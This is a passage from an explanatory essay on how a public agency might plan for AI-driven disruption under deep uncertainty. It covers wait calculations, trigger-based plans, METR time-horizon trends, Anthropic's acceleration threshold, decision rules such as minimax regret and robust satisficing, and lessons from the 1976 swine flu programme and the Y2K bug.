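In the top row, the trial beats waiting if it costs less than 0.6, the amount by which it improves the later decision. More uncertainty makes waiting and the trial more valuable, because the company can decline to go ahead if AI disappoints, but doesn't change the value of full use now. Faster progress makes every choice more valuable, but full use now gains the least. However, if the system could capture 80% of later improvements, full use now would be worth 0.8 in the top row and would beat any trial that cost money.

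Tewari judges a trial by whether the organisation can still use what it learned after the AI has changed. A polished demonstration with one model may teach almost nothing that lasts. If one of the agency's offices made payments by hand for a month, the agency would learn which records are missing and which staff need training, and these lessons would also be useful in a cyberattack or if a supplier failed. Tewari also recommends deciding beforehand which results would lead to full use and which would end the project, since a trial without such a rule can continue for years as a regular expense.

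The model makes waiting look better than it would be for the agency. A company that waits usually loses only a year of profit, while the agency could suffer the whole disruption during that year. Tewari includes a loss from waiting when competitors may take a company's customers, and the agency would have to enter a much larger loss. The model also assumes, optimistically, that a trial's lessons are certain and that adaptable systems cost nothing.

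### When progress overtakes early work

In some projects, starting earlier can mean finishing later. Andrew Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calculated when a crew should leave for Barnard's Star, six light years away. If ships keep getting faster, a crew that leaves now may arrive to find that people who left later have already settled there. But if everyone keeps waiting for a better ship, nobody goes. Kennedy's "wait calculation" shows that, with steady progress, there is a departure date that gives the earliest arrival.

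The same calculation applies to any job whose tools are improving. If the speed of the work doubles every D years, waiting leads to an earlier finish as long as the job would still take more than about 1.44 × D years. After that, a month of waiting saves less than a month of work. Suppose a project would take ten years with today's tools, and the tools double in speed every two years. The best time to start is 3.6 years from now, when the project will take 2.9 years. It will then be finished 6.5 years from now instead of ten.

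The calculation assumes that whoever starts early is stuck with the early tools, as a crew in deep space would be. That is roughly true of a factory or a payment system designed around one supplier's software. But researchers can switch to better AI halfway through a project and so, in Tewari's terms, capture nearly all of the later improvement. Starting early won't make them finish later, although some of their early effort may be wasted.

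Better tools also do little to speed up some stages, such as passing a law or earning the public's trust. The agency could reasonably put off choosing software while starting work on staff training and legal powers immediately. Waiting is also risky if progress might stop. If the tools in the example never improved again, a team that waited 3.6 years would finish after 13.6 years instead of 10.

### Plans with triggers

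An organisation that decides to wait should specify in advance which observable events, called triggers, will start a review or a prepared action. One of the best-known plans that use triggers is Thames Estuary 2100, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London and the estuary from tidal floods.

Nobody knew how fast the sea would rise, and building for the worst case at once would have been very expensive. The planners of the Thames flood defences instead drew up several sequences of measures, called adaptive pathways, and worked out when it would still be possible to switch between them. The measures range from repairing and raising existing walls to building a new barrier. Officials monitor ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and can bring decisions forward if the water rises faster than expected. Because a major new barrier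 takes decades to plan and build, they intend to decide by 2040 what will succeed the current Thames Barrier arrangements, so that it can be working by 2070.

Sea level suits this method well because it rises by millimetres a year and people broadly agree on how to measure it. AI is harder to track, but Sarma and colleagues suggest two concrete triggers for rethinking any plan that assumes a late arrival: AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

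They would also use different evidence for different policies. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests before release, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists. Help for workers can respond to visible changes in jobs and wages, but the laws and offices behind retraining and unemployment insurance take years to set up, so governments have to put them in place before layoffs start.

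Sarma and colleagues warn against turning such indicators into "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

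These are good reasons not to automate a drastic response, but they don't count against an automatic review. A review takes little effort, and a fixed rule for holding one makes it harder for officials to explain away the evidence. If a preparation is slow and easy to cancel, it also makes sense for work to begin automatically when the trigger is reached, unless someone decides to stop it. Otherwise, arguing about whether to start uses up the time the trigger was supposed to provide.

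The second suggested trigger may be close. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If the share kept rising by about four points a month, it would pass half in February 2027. But "led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while humans supervised, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Officials could easily disagree about whether such work counts as substantially automated.

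### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic also has a trigger, and the events of November 2026 show how hard it is to tell when AI has crossed even a carefully defined line. According to Cotra, the company's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects improvement in its models at twice the rate of the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI itself rather than, for instance, more computing power.

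Early that month, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In its report of 5 November, METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times on clearly defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The next day, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing dated 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

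A threshold that counted only observed progress would have been hard to apply here, because METR's interval extends well above and below two. Counting expectations avoids that problem and gives people more time to prepare, but it requires outsiders to trust the company's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions and say how far these depended on the redacted evidence. That is a fair compromise for a company with real secrets, but a government that wanted to tie its own plans to the threshold would need someone who had seen that evidence and could speak freely to officials.

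### Setting a trigger early enough

A trigger has to come before the danger by at least the lead time of the preparation. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, can show how early that is. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which an AI system is expected to succeed half the time. It measures difficulty rather than how long the AI works, since AI usually finishes several times faster than a person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

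Suppose the agency expects serious disruption once AI can do tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings, so AI would reach that level in about 9.5 months, around September 2027. If the agency needs 18 months to prepare and starts now, it would finish more than eight months late.

To find the right trigger, the agency should count backwards from the danger:

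trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Eighteen months is five doublings, so the trigger should have been 167 ÷ 32, or about 5 hours. On the same trend, AI passed that level around March 2026, when the ability to do a five-hour task may not have seemed alarming.

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the long-run doubling time at 196 days. The table shows the trigger an agency would need for each doubling time to be ready for month-long tasks.

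| Lead time | Trigger if horizons double every 3.6 months | Trigger if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 53 hours | 92 hours |
| 12 months | 17 hours | 51 hours |
| 18 months | 5 hours | 28 hours |
| 36 months | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

An agency that used the seven-month figure for its 18-month preparation would have set its trigger at 28 hours and would only now be about to start preparing, even though every official had followed the plan correctly. To guard against this, the plan should also include a trigger for checking the doubling time.

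At the faster rate, a preparation that takes three years would have needed a trigger at ten minutes, which AI passed long ago, so there is no point in watching for a sign. The agency has to start now, accept that it may be late, or find a quicker version. It can often shorten the lead time by doing the slow parts in advance, such as writing the contracts and training the first staff. If that cut the upgrade from 18 months to six, the trigger would move from 5 hours to 53 hours. AI is three or four months from that level on the current trend, so the agency could watch the evidence until then before spending the rest. Much of the core programme's value comes from shortening lead times, because the chance q of a timely warning depends on how quickly the agency can use one.

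### How far the trend can be trusted

The estimate of 9.5 months is less precise than it looks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's earlier analysis with more allowance for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of up to that size in the 27-hour figure would put month-long tasks 5 to 14 months away. That figure may be even less reliable than the earlier ones, because most of the human times for METR's latest tasks are estimated rather than measured, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

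Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Growth rates that include the easier range can make later progress look more certain than it is.

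A bigger problem is that the test tasks are tidier than most work. METR explains that they are self-contained, have clear criteria for success and come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human testers are also new to each task, so a "two-hour task" would take two hours for a new employee, not for someone who knows the project well.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that this matters a lot. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would have taken a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would have taken four to eight. By that measure, the agents have even odds of completing a task that would take a person around two or three hours, rather than 27. The March figures were 23% and 13%, so progress was fast here too, although part of the gain may come from staff learning which tasks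 to hand over.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data with projections from METR's chart at 80% reliability. The projected horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If horizons on real work lagged by a factor of 33 but grew at the same rate, AI would reach any given task length about 18 months later than projected, and month-long tasks would be more than two years away. Naam finds that real-world horizons are also growing more slowly, which would make the wait longer.

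Other tests support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Faisal reports that when METR asked models to design tests for its own research, its staff judged none of the tests good enough, though the best recent model came much closer than any had a year earlier.

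Progress could also be faster than the trend. The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6 months, and it could fall further if AI keeps speeding up AI research. METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. METR had also seen no slowdown since then. But a curve that eventually levels off can also look exponential at first, so past results can't show whether or when progress will level off.

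The agency should therefore choose its indicator based on the harm it is most worried about. Breaking into a computer system is a task with a checkable answer, much like those in METR's tests, so the 9.5-month estimate is a reasonable guide to attacks on the agency's software. If preparing for those attacks takes 18 months, the agency should already have started. If it is more worried about AI doing its clerical work, where much depends on context and judgement, company data on real tasks are a better guide. Based on Naam's comparison with OpenAI, and assuming equal growth rates, the agency could monitor those data for another nine or ten months before it had to start preparing.

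## Choosing when no one agrees on the probabilities

Suppose the members of the agency's board accept every figure in its plans except p, the chance of a disruption. One member believes Toby Ord's 1 in 5, another believes the early forecasters' 90%, and a third thinks any number would be made up. This is an example of deep uncertainty. The board still has to choose, and decision theorists have proposed several rules that don't require an agreed p.

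### Four rules and the agency's regret table

The table shows what each choice would cost the agency, in millions of pounds, and its regret, which is how much more it would cost than the cheapest choice in the same scenario. If the disruption comes, full preparation costs 40 and doing nothing costs 100, so doing nothing has a regret of 60. We assume for now that the agency can't upgrade its preparations later.

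| Choice | Cost if disruption | Cost if none | Regret if disruption | Regret if none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Core programme | 74 | 4 | 34 | 4 |
| Full preparation | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Four common rules use these figures differently:

- The worst-case rule compares the worst result of each choice. These are 100, 74 and 40, so the agency should buy full preparation.
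- The equal-weights rule treats every scenario as equally likely. The average costs are 50, 39 and 30, so full preparation wins again.
- Minimax regret compares the greatest regret each choice could leave. These are 60, 34 and 20, which also favours full preparation.
- Satisficing means setting a limit in advance and choosing the option that stays within it in the most scenarios. If the agency would have to delay pensions once its costs passed £60 million, only full preparation is acceptable in both.

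This agreement is weaker support for full preparation than it seems. On expected cost, full preparation is best only if p is above 0.32. Equal weights set p at 0.5, and the worst-case rule is based only on the disruption. The board member who believes Ord could fairly object that none of the four results depends on her estimate.

Each rule also has faults. Under the worst-case rule, the agency would buy full preparation even at £53 million, which would save £1 million in a disruption and waste an extra £49 million if none came. Minimax regret counts the losses from preparing too much as well as too little, so under that rule the agency would choose the core programme once full preparation cost more than £27 million.

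When every scenario gets equal weight, the weight on disruption depends on how people divide the future into scenarios. Suppose the board lists early arrival, late arrival, no arrival and arrival in an unexpected form, and only early arrival would bring the disruption while the programme lasts. The disruption's weight then falls from a half to a quarter, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. The core programme becomes the cheapest choice, at 21.5 compared with 25 for each of the others.

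The result of satisficing depends on the limit. With a limit of £75 million, the core programme and full preparation are both acceptable in both scenarios, so the board needs another reason to choose between them. With a limit of £30 million, no option is acceptable if the disruption comes.

Minimax regret is also easy to confuse with choosing a low-regret action. A low-regret action has to do better than inaction, or only slightly worse, whether or not a disruption occurs. The core programme qualifies because it saves a net £26 million in a disruption and loses only £4 million otherwise. Full preparation does not, because it could waste £20 million. Minimax regret still favours full preparation because it compares each choice with the best one in hindsight. In a disruption, the core programme would be £34 million worse than full preparation, which is more than the £20 million that full preparation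 could waste.

This result comes from comparing only the *greatest* regrets. If the board averages the regrets at p = 0.2, they come to 12, 10 and 16, and the core programme has the lowest average, just as it had the lowest expected cost. Minimax regret also takes no account of how often warnings fail. If the agency can upgrade after a warning, the core programme's greatest regret is still 34 because the warning might not come in time, whether that happens half the time or once in a thousand.

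### How an extra option changes the ranking

Suppose someone points out that the agency could sell its backup data centre for £30 million. Without it, a disruption would cost the agency £180 million, or £150 million after the sale price. The regrets are now:

| Choice | Regret if disruption | Regret if none | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Core programme | 34 | 34 | 34 |
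| Full preparation | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Sell the data centre | 110 | 0 | 110 |

Minimax regret now favours the core programme. The sale is the worst option by this rule and nobody intends to choose it, but its £30 million increases the regret of the other three options if no disruption comes. Their costs and effects haven't changed.

That is a serious fault in a rule for committees, because a board member who wanted the cheaper programme could propose the sale just to change the result. The agency can reduce the problem if it removes options it would never take and then calculates regret, but the board may argue about which options those are.

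Regret measures something officials care about. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, who developed methods for deep uncertainty at RAND, recommended it because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish in retrospect. An inquiry after a disruption would certainly ask why the agency hadn't bought the payment system, but would be less likely to ask about a sale nobody had seriously considered.

### Starting from the options

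A board can also postpone the argument about probabilities until it knows which ones matter. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank working paper (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014), contrasts two ways of making a decision. In an "agree-on-assumptions" process, people settle on a forecast and then look for the best plan under it. In an "agree-on-decisions" process, they test the plans under everyone's assumptions and then look for a plan they can all accept.

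A $20 billion system to protect New Orleans from the strongest hurricanes shows what can go wrong when people try to settle the assumptions before making a decision. Suppose such a storm has a 1 in 500 chance of striking each year and would cause about $25 billion of losses. The system's expected benefit is then $6 billion if future benefits are discounted by 3% a year, or $1.3 billion at 7%, so it isn't worth building. With other defensible assumptions about climate change, damage and side effects, the benefit could be anywhere from $0.6 billion to $92 billion. Because the assumptions largely determine the answer, people press for the ones that favour the project they already want.

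In a second, invented example, four experts advise a local government on managing a forest and preventing floods. One expects the climate to stay the same, one expects more rain, and two expect less rain but disagree about the demand for timber. Kalra and colleagues score three plans under the future each expert expects. Plan 1 does best if the climate stays the same, but if rain increases, it scores −2 while Plan 2 scores 3, a regret of 5. Plans 2 and 3 never have a regret above 1, so the government can drop Plan 1 without deciding which expert is right.

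The experts don't have to agree on how much each outcome is worth either. For example, officials can count lives saved separately from money instead of first agreeing on the monetary value of a life.

Lempert (2025), one of Kalra's co-authors, argues more broadly in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can undermine trust in experts and lead to worse decisions. But the reversed order doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate the analysis. Someone who would have fought over the forecast can fight over which futures to test or what counts as an acceptable result, though these choices are easier for others to see than an assumption buried in a model.

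### Robust Decision Making step by step

Robust Decision Making is a method that RAND researchers developed around 2000 for testing plans in this way. Kalra and colleagues describe how the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water utility in Southern California, used it:

1. **Propose a plan.** The utility started with its existing long-term plan. It wanted a reliable supply at a low total cost, including the cost of importing water during shortages. Results from 21 climate models ranged from 0.1 to 2.1°C of warming, and from 19% less winter rain and snow to 8% more.
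2. **Run it through many futures.** Analysts simulated the plan in 200 futures that combined different assumptions about the climate, the local economy, costs and the utility's own ability to carry out the plan. Costs were unacceptably high in 120 of them.
3. **Find where it fails.** The plan was most vulnerable when the climate was drier, less imported water was available and less water soaked into the ground.
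4. **Revise it and test again.** The utility suggested eight additions, such as using water more efficiently and storing the surplus from wet years. Managers compared how much each version helped with how hard it would be to carry out.

They kept the plan flexible and expanded water recycling and storage early. The number of high-cost futures fell from 120 to 25, and even customers who doubted climate change supported the result.

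The analysts had not said how likely each future was, so the chance of high costs did not necessarily fall from 60% to 12.5%. The case was also easy in an important way, because the managers didn't have to decide how much extra to pay for safety. Every expanded version of the plan lowered both costs and vulnerability.

Suppose the public agency, which would have to pay, proposes the core programme with an upgrade that takes 18 months. It tests this plan in 15 futures, each combining a loss of £50, £100 or £150 million with a warning 3, 6, 12, 18 or 24 months ahead. With a limit of £60 million, the plan fails in the six futures that have a loss of at least £100 million and a warning of a year or less.

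The agency now revises the plan, spending another £2 million to write contracts and train staff in advance, which cuts the upgrade time to six months. The revised plan fails in only two futures, both of which involve a severe disruption with three months' warning. Buying full preparation today would cover these two as well. If no disruption came, full preparation would cost £20 million, while the revised plan would cost £6 million as long as there was no false alarm. The board therefore has to decide whether a severe disruption at three months' notice is likely enough to justify another £14 million, and does not have to agree on when transformative AI will arrive.

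The LessWrong post *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai* recommends using this method for AI on a larger scale, by generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that do well in almost all of them, instead of preparing for the likeliest few. But running thousands of scenarios is useful only if the model is roughly right about how each one leads to results. Water engineers know how rain fills a reservoir, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI that can do most office work would affect a benefits agency, and running a bad model thousands of times would only repeat its errors. The agency's 15 futures are crude, but the board can at least check the arithmetic.

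Testing plans against a fixed list of futures can also leave out new evidence about how likely each future is. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends policies that work across several futures, and cites OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from a plateau in AI progress to continued acceleration. The OECD said it couldn't rule out any of them on the evidence. METR's November report on faster progress at Anthropic makes a plateau less likely without ruling it out. A government that counted only the scenarios in which a policy worked would get the same total before and after that report.

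### Whether the probabilities come back in

Robust satisficing means choosing the option that gives acceptable results over the widest range of futures. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask whether it avoids probabilities. To say that one plan works in *more* futures than another, someone has to count or weigh the futures, and the weights may in effect be probabilities. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta had already accepted this in 1972, noting that choosing by their measure of robustness was equivalent to using equal weights, with acceptable results worth 1 and unacceptable results worth 0.

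The agency's test has the same problem. Its revised plan failed in two of 15 futures, but would have failed in eight if the analysts had tested warnings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 24 months. In the forest example, Kalra and colleagues use average regret to separate Plans 2 and 3, and call equal probabilities defensible when there is no other information. Since two of the four experts expect less rain and one expects more, weighting their forecasts equally treats a drier future as twice as likely as a wetter one.

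One possible answer is to count probabilities instead of futures. The board could consider every value of p that the evidence allows, say from 0.2 to 0.9, and ask over how much of this range each plan has an acceptable expected cost. But the statistician Leonard Savage objected to this kind of approach. If the board gives weights to the possible values of p, it can average them into a single probability, so giving equal weight to 0.2 and 0.9 is the same as believing 0.55.

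Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply on behalf of robust satisficing. Savage's argument assumes that one value in the range is correct and the board doesn't know which. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, hold that when evidence is incomplete, even a perfectly rational person would have no exact probability. On that view, "somewhere between 20% and 90%" would be the complete answer. No single value in the range would be correct, so the weights could not be the chances that each value is correct.

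Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how convincing this reply is. People who use these methods often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also doesn't work as a defense of counting futures, because exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to escape in that case.

The objection is weaker against Robust Decision Making than against robust satisficing as a rule for the final choice. The agency can discover, without assigning weights to possible futures, that its plan fails when warnings are short. It needs weights only to decide whether that failure matters enough to pay to prevent it.

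### Why settle for good enough

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should want an acceptable result instead of the best one. The economist Herbert Simon, who developed the idea of satisficing, had a good answer for people still searching for options. A shopper who takes the first ripe, cheap apple saves the time of inspecting every apple in the shop. But this answer doesn't help the agency's board, which already knows all its options.

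Mogensen and Thorstad find an answer based on voting more promising. They treat each probability that fits the evidence as a voter. Under an older rule by Martin Starr, each voter names its single best option, and the option with the most votes wins. If 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer the tax alone, the combined policy wins. But if someone splits the combined policy into two versions, one with a larger subsidy, its supporters may divide 30–30, and the tax alone will then win with 40%.

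Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which voters support every option they find acceptable. If a combined policy is split into two versions, most supporters of one would also accept the other, so the split does no harm. This matters for planning because officials can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

The defence works only if "acceptable" has a fixed meaning. Researchers who use Robust Decision Making usually define it as low regret, so an extra option can change the standard for all the others, as it did with the data centre. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed limit, like the agency's £60 million. They add that a catastrophe is bad in itself. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have stopped it, regret would be zero, but we would still call it a catastrophe.

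A fixed limit has its own drawback, however. If the limit is £60 million, a result of £61 million counts as a failure just as much as £600 million does. Mogensen and Thorstad also admit that approval voting may not be the best system, since others don't require a limit. They consider this the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing for long-term policy. Their argument is a good reason to prefer fixed limits to regret limits, but a much weaker reason to ignore how far a plan falls short.

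### The case for rough probabilities

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief that people should revise as evidence arrives, think the board is giving up too soon. Mogensen and Thorstad quote the philosopher John Broome, who accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't settle all the probabilities. He still advises us to "stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded", and to make the best estimates we can.

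The agency's own figures support him to some extent. If it chooses full preparation over the core programme, it is acting as if p were above 0.32, even if no one says so. Stating that number lets others challenge it and shows how little the board has to agree on. If p is either 0.2 or 0.9, the weighted average passes 0.32 once the early forecasters get more than about a sixth of the weight, so a member who thinks those forecasters are probably wrong could still vote for full preparation.

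The usual objection is that the best plan for one rough guess may be terrible for other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. If the board settles on 0.2, it will buy the core programme. If 0.9 turns out to be the better estimate, that choice has an expected cost of 67, compared with 38 for full preparation. The opposite mistake is much smaller, since at 0.2 the expected cost of full preparation is only 6 higher than that of the core programme. A careful Bayesian would notice this too, because averaging over the whole range takes both mistakes into account, so the danger comes from treating a rough guess as firm.

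Thorstad's *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* (2025) suggests how both sides could be right. The correct choice may be the one with the highest expected value, even if calculating expected values isn't the best way to find it. Someone who calculated the expected value of every kindness to their family would probably become a worse parent. Similarly, a committee might come closer to the best choice by testing its plans in many possible futures than by calculating expected values from guesses. He thinks these methods suit large institutions, which have the resources for the modelling, make decisions in groups and face high stakes. His short summary of the argument, *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, adds that an institution can easily explain decisions made this way.

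This is a sensible division of labour, but we have little evidence that the procedure leads to better outcomes. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the methods are recent and the decisions play out over decades. The studies they mention looked at how people use the tools and what they think of them, because the long-run results aren't known yet.

The planners who regulate water levels in the Great Lakes combined both approaches. According to Kalra and colleagues, they first asked boaters, power companies, environmental groups and others which lake levels would be unacceptable, and worked out which climates would produce those levels under each plan. They then estimated how plausible these climates were, giving ranges where their sources disagreed. Working in this order meant they needed probabilities only for the conditions that could change the decision. They found that even the two best plans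 would fail in some quite plausible climates, so they recommended continuing to adjust the chosen plan as evidence came in.

### Which rule to use

The agency can usually start by calculating the value of p at which its choice would change. If everyone's estimate falls on the same side of that value, the disagreement doesn't matter, and the board should use expected value. It should also use expected value when the possible losses are small and the agency can recover from them, because good and bad luck tend to even out over many such decisions. Kalra and colleagues give the example of a farmer choosing between a crop with steady yields and one that does better in normal weather but fails in a drought. With savings or insurance, the farmer can reasonably plant the riskier crop.

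Regret is more useful when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold but people can agree on a range. The board should then remove any option that nobody would take, calculate each remaining option's *expected* cost at both ends of the range, and choose the one whose greatest regret is smallest. This uses what the board knows about p, which plain minimax regret ignores.

When people can't agree even on a range of probabilities, or when one bad result would be impossible to recover from, the board should set a fixed limit, look for the conditions in which each plan breaks it, and revise the plans. It should write down the limit and the list of futures to test before it sees any results, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a favourite plan. If two plans stay within the limit, it can take the cheaper one.

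The agency's board can agree on a range of 0.2 to 0.9 if the third member accepts that the truth probably lies between the other two members' forecasts. Suppose the agency can also upgrade after a warning, using the alarm system that acts on moderate signs, with 80% timely warnings and 30% false alarms. The core programme with that upgrade has an expected cost of 16.4 at the low end of the range and 43 at the high end, compared with 24 and 38 for full preparation. Its greatest expected regret is 5, compared with 7.6 for full preparation, so the board should buy the core programme and watch for warnings. Averaging the two forecasts to 55% narrowly favours the same choice, at an expected cost of 29.7 compared with 31.

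## Lessons from swine flu, the year 2000 bug and quantum codebreaking

The agency's board had a range of probabilities, a price for each option and a plan for upgrading after a warning. US health officials had none of these in March 1976, when they spent two weeks deciding whether to vaccinate the whole country against a flu that might never spread.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one soldier died. Some of the sick had a type of flu virus that normally infects pigs. Scientists thought it was related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed more than half a million Americans. David Sencer, who then ran the government's Center for Disease Control (CDC), and his colleague Donald Millar wrote in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that blood tests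 showed the virus had passed from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits. In two human infections in the previous two years, it had not spread beyond families who had contact with pigs.

Nobody gave President Gerald Ford a numerical forecast. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), the fullest study of his decision, found that experts privately put the chance of a pandemic at about 2% to 20%. Politicians instead heard the word "possibility" and had the 1918 pandemic in mind. On 24 March Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American, and Congress soon agreed.

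The pandemic never came, and the programme had many other problems. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* lists a batch of vaccine made from the wrong strain, a dispute over who would pay if the vaccine harmed people, and a cluster of deaths among elderly people in Pittsburgh soon after their injections. Vaccination began on 1 October. About 45 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended vaccination on 16 December, according to Sencer in *Swine-Origin Influenza*.

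Officials suspended the swine flu vaccination programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and sometimes death. Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues, who investigated for the CDC, counted 1,098 patients who fell ill between October and the end of January, of whom 532 had recently been vaccinated. Some of those 532 would have become ill anyway. The investigators estimated that the vaccine had caused just under one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which suggests about 400 in total.

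### Making the vaccine and giving it

Neustadt and Fineberg's best-known criticism is that officials decided more in March than they had to. Manufacturers had to start at once if the country was to have vaccine by the autumn, but the government could have paid for the vaccine, stored it, and begun vaccinating only if the virus appeared somewhere else. Stockpiling had option value because it would have left open the choice of whether to vaccinate. Instead, the government decided on the same day both to buy the vaccine and to use it.

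Russell Alexander, a member of the CDC's advisory committee, had raised this possibility. He thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million bodies. But he spoke so mildly, Neustadt and Fineberg found, that other members barely remembered him mentioning a stockpile. Alexander also wanted to know what new information would change the committee's mind, but it never settled on an answer. An answer would have given the programme a trigger. Instead, vaccination started on schedule even though the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak of swine flu. The first lesson in the book's closing chapter, *Reflections*, is the need to build a basis for reviewing a programme later.

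Manufacturers had also unnecessarily combined the swine flu vaccine for elderly and chronically ill people with one against that year's ordinary flu, so the suspension left the people at most risk without protection against either. Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, writes in his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's book that less than two weeks after taking office he had to decide whether to release the stocks. He released them for high-risk patients.

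Sencer and Millar defend the programme, arguing that if the virus had spread, it would have harmed far more people than the vaccine did, and that when lives are at stake it is better to do too much than too little. A rough calculation supports them more than the programme's reputation would suggest. Vaccinating all 215 million Americans would have caused about 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and, since about one patient in twenty dies, roughly 100 deaths. The 1957 flu pandemic killed around 116,000 Americans by the CDC's current estimate. If a vaccine could prevent half that many deaths, vaccinating everyone would prevent more deaths than it caused whenever the chance of a pandemic was above about 1 in 500. The lowest expert estimate in March was ten times higher.

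The calculation leaves out paralysis, money and damaged trust, and the probability had fallen by October. It also compares vaccination with doing nothing, although officials could also have stockpiled the vaccine. The drawback of stockpiling was that flu can cross a country in weeks, and the programme reached only about 4 million people a week. At that pace, covering everyone would have taken a year. A stockpile would have been a good substitute only if officials had also prepared to deliver it much faster, by training vaccinators and settling the insurance dispute in advance.

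In 1976, officials had reason to buy the swine flu vaccine, but much less reason to commit six months ahead to using it, with no arrangement for changing their minds. Discover also describes an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination, a harm that no 1976 budget included.

### The year 2000 bug

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved memory by storing years as two digits. On 1 January 2000, a computer that read "00" as 1900 might calculate that a pensioner had a negative age, or reject a payment as a century overdue. The date was certain, but nobody knew how many programs had the fault, how many of those would fail, or whether failures would spread between organisations.

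The technology research company Gartner estimated the worldwide cost of repairing the year 2000 bug at $300–600 billion, a figure that was widely quoted. In November 1999 the US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion, or roughly 1% of annual national output. The federal government's share was about $8.5 billion.

Very little went wrong when the year 2000 arrived. Power, banking and air travel kept working almost everywhere. In Sheffield, England, a laboratory computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. The Pentagon lost access to information from some spy satellites for several hours, and traced the failure to the software repair rather than the original bug.

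People still disagree about why the New Year passed quietly. Some credit the repairs, because engineers had found and fixed real faults during testing, including faults in systems that paid wages and cleared bank transfers. Others think much of the work was unnecessary. The economist John Quiggin argued in a 2005 paper that most of the spending had been unproductive or at least misdirected.

The best evidence for Quiggin's view comes from countries and businesses that did little to prepare. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, and many small American businesses made no preparations, yet none of them suffered much more than the big spenders. Some evidence was also available before the deadline. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April, July or October 1999, so their accounting software had to handle the new date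 early, and few reported serious trouble.

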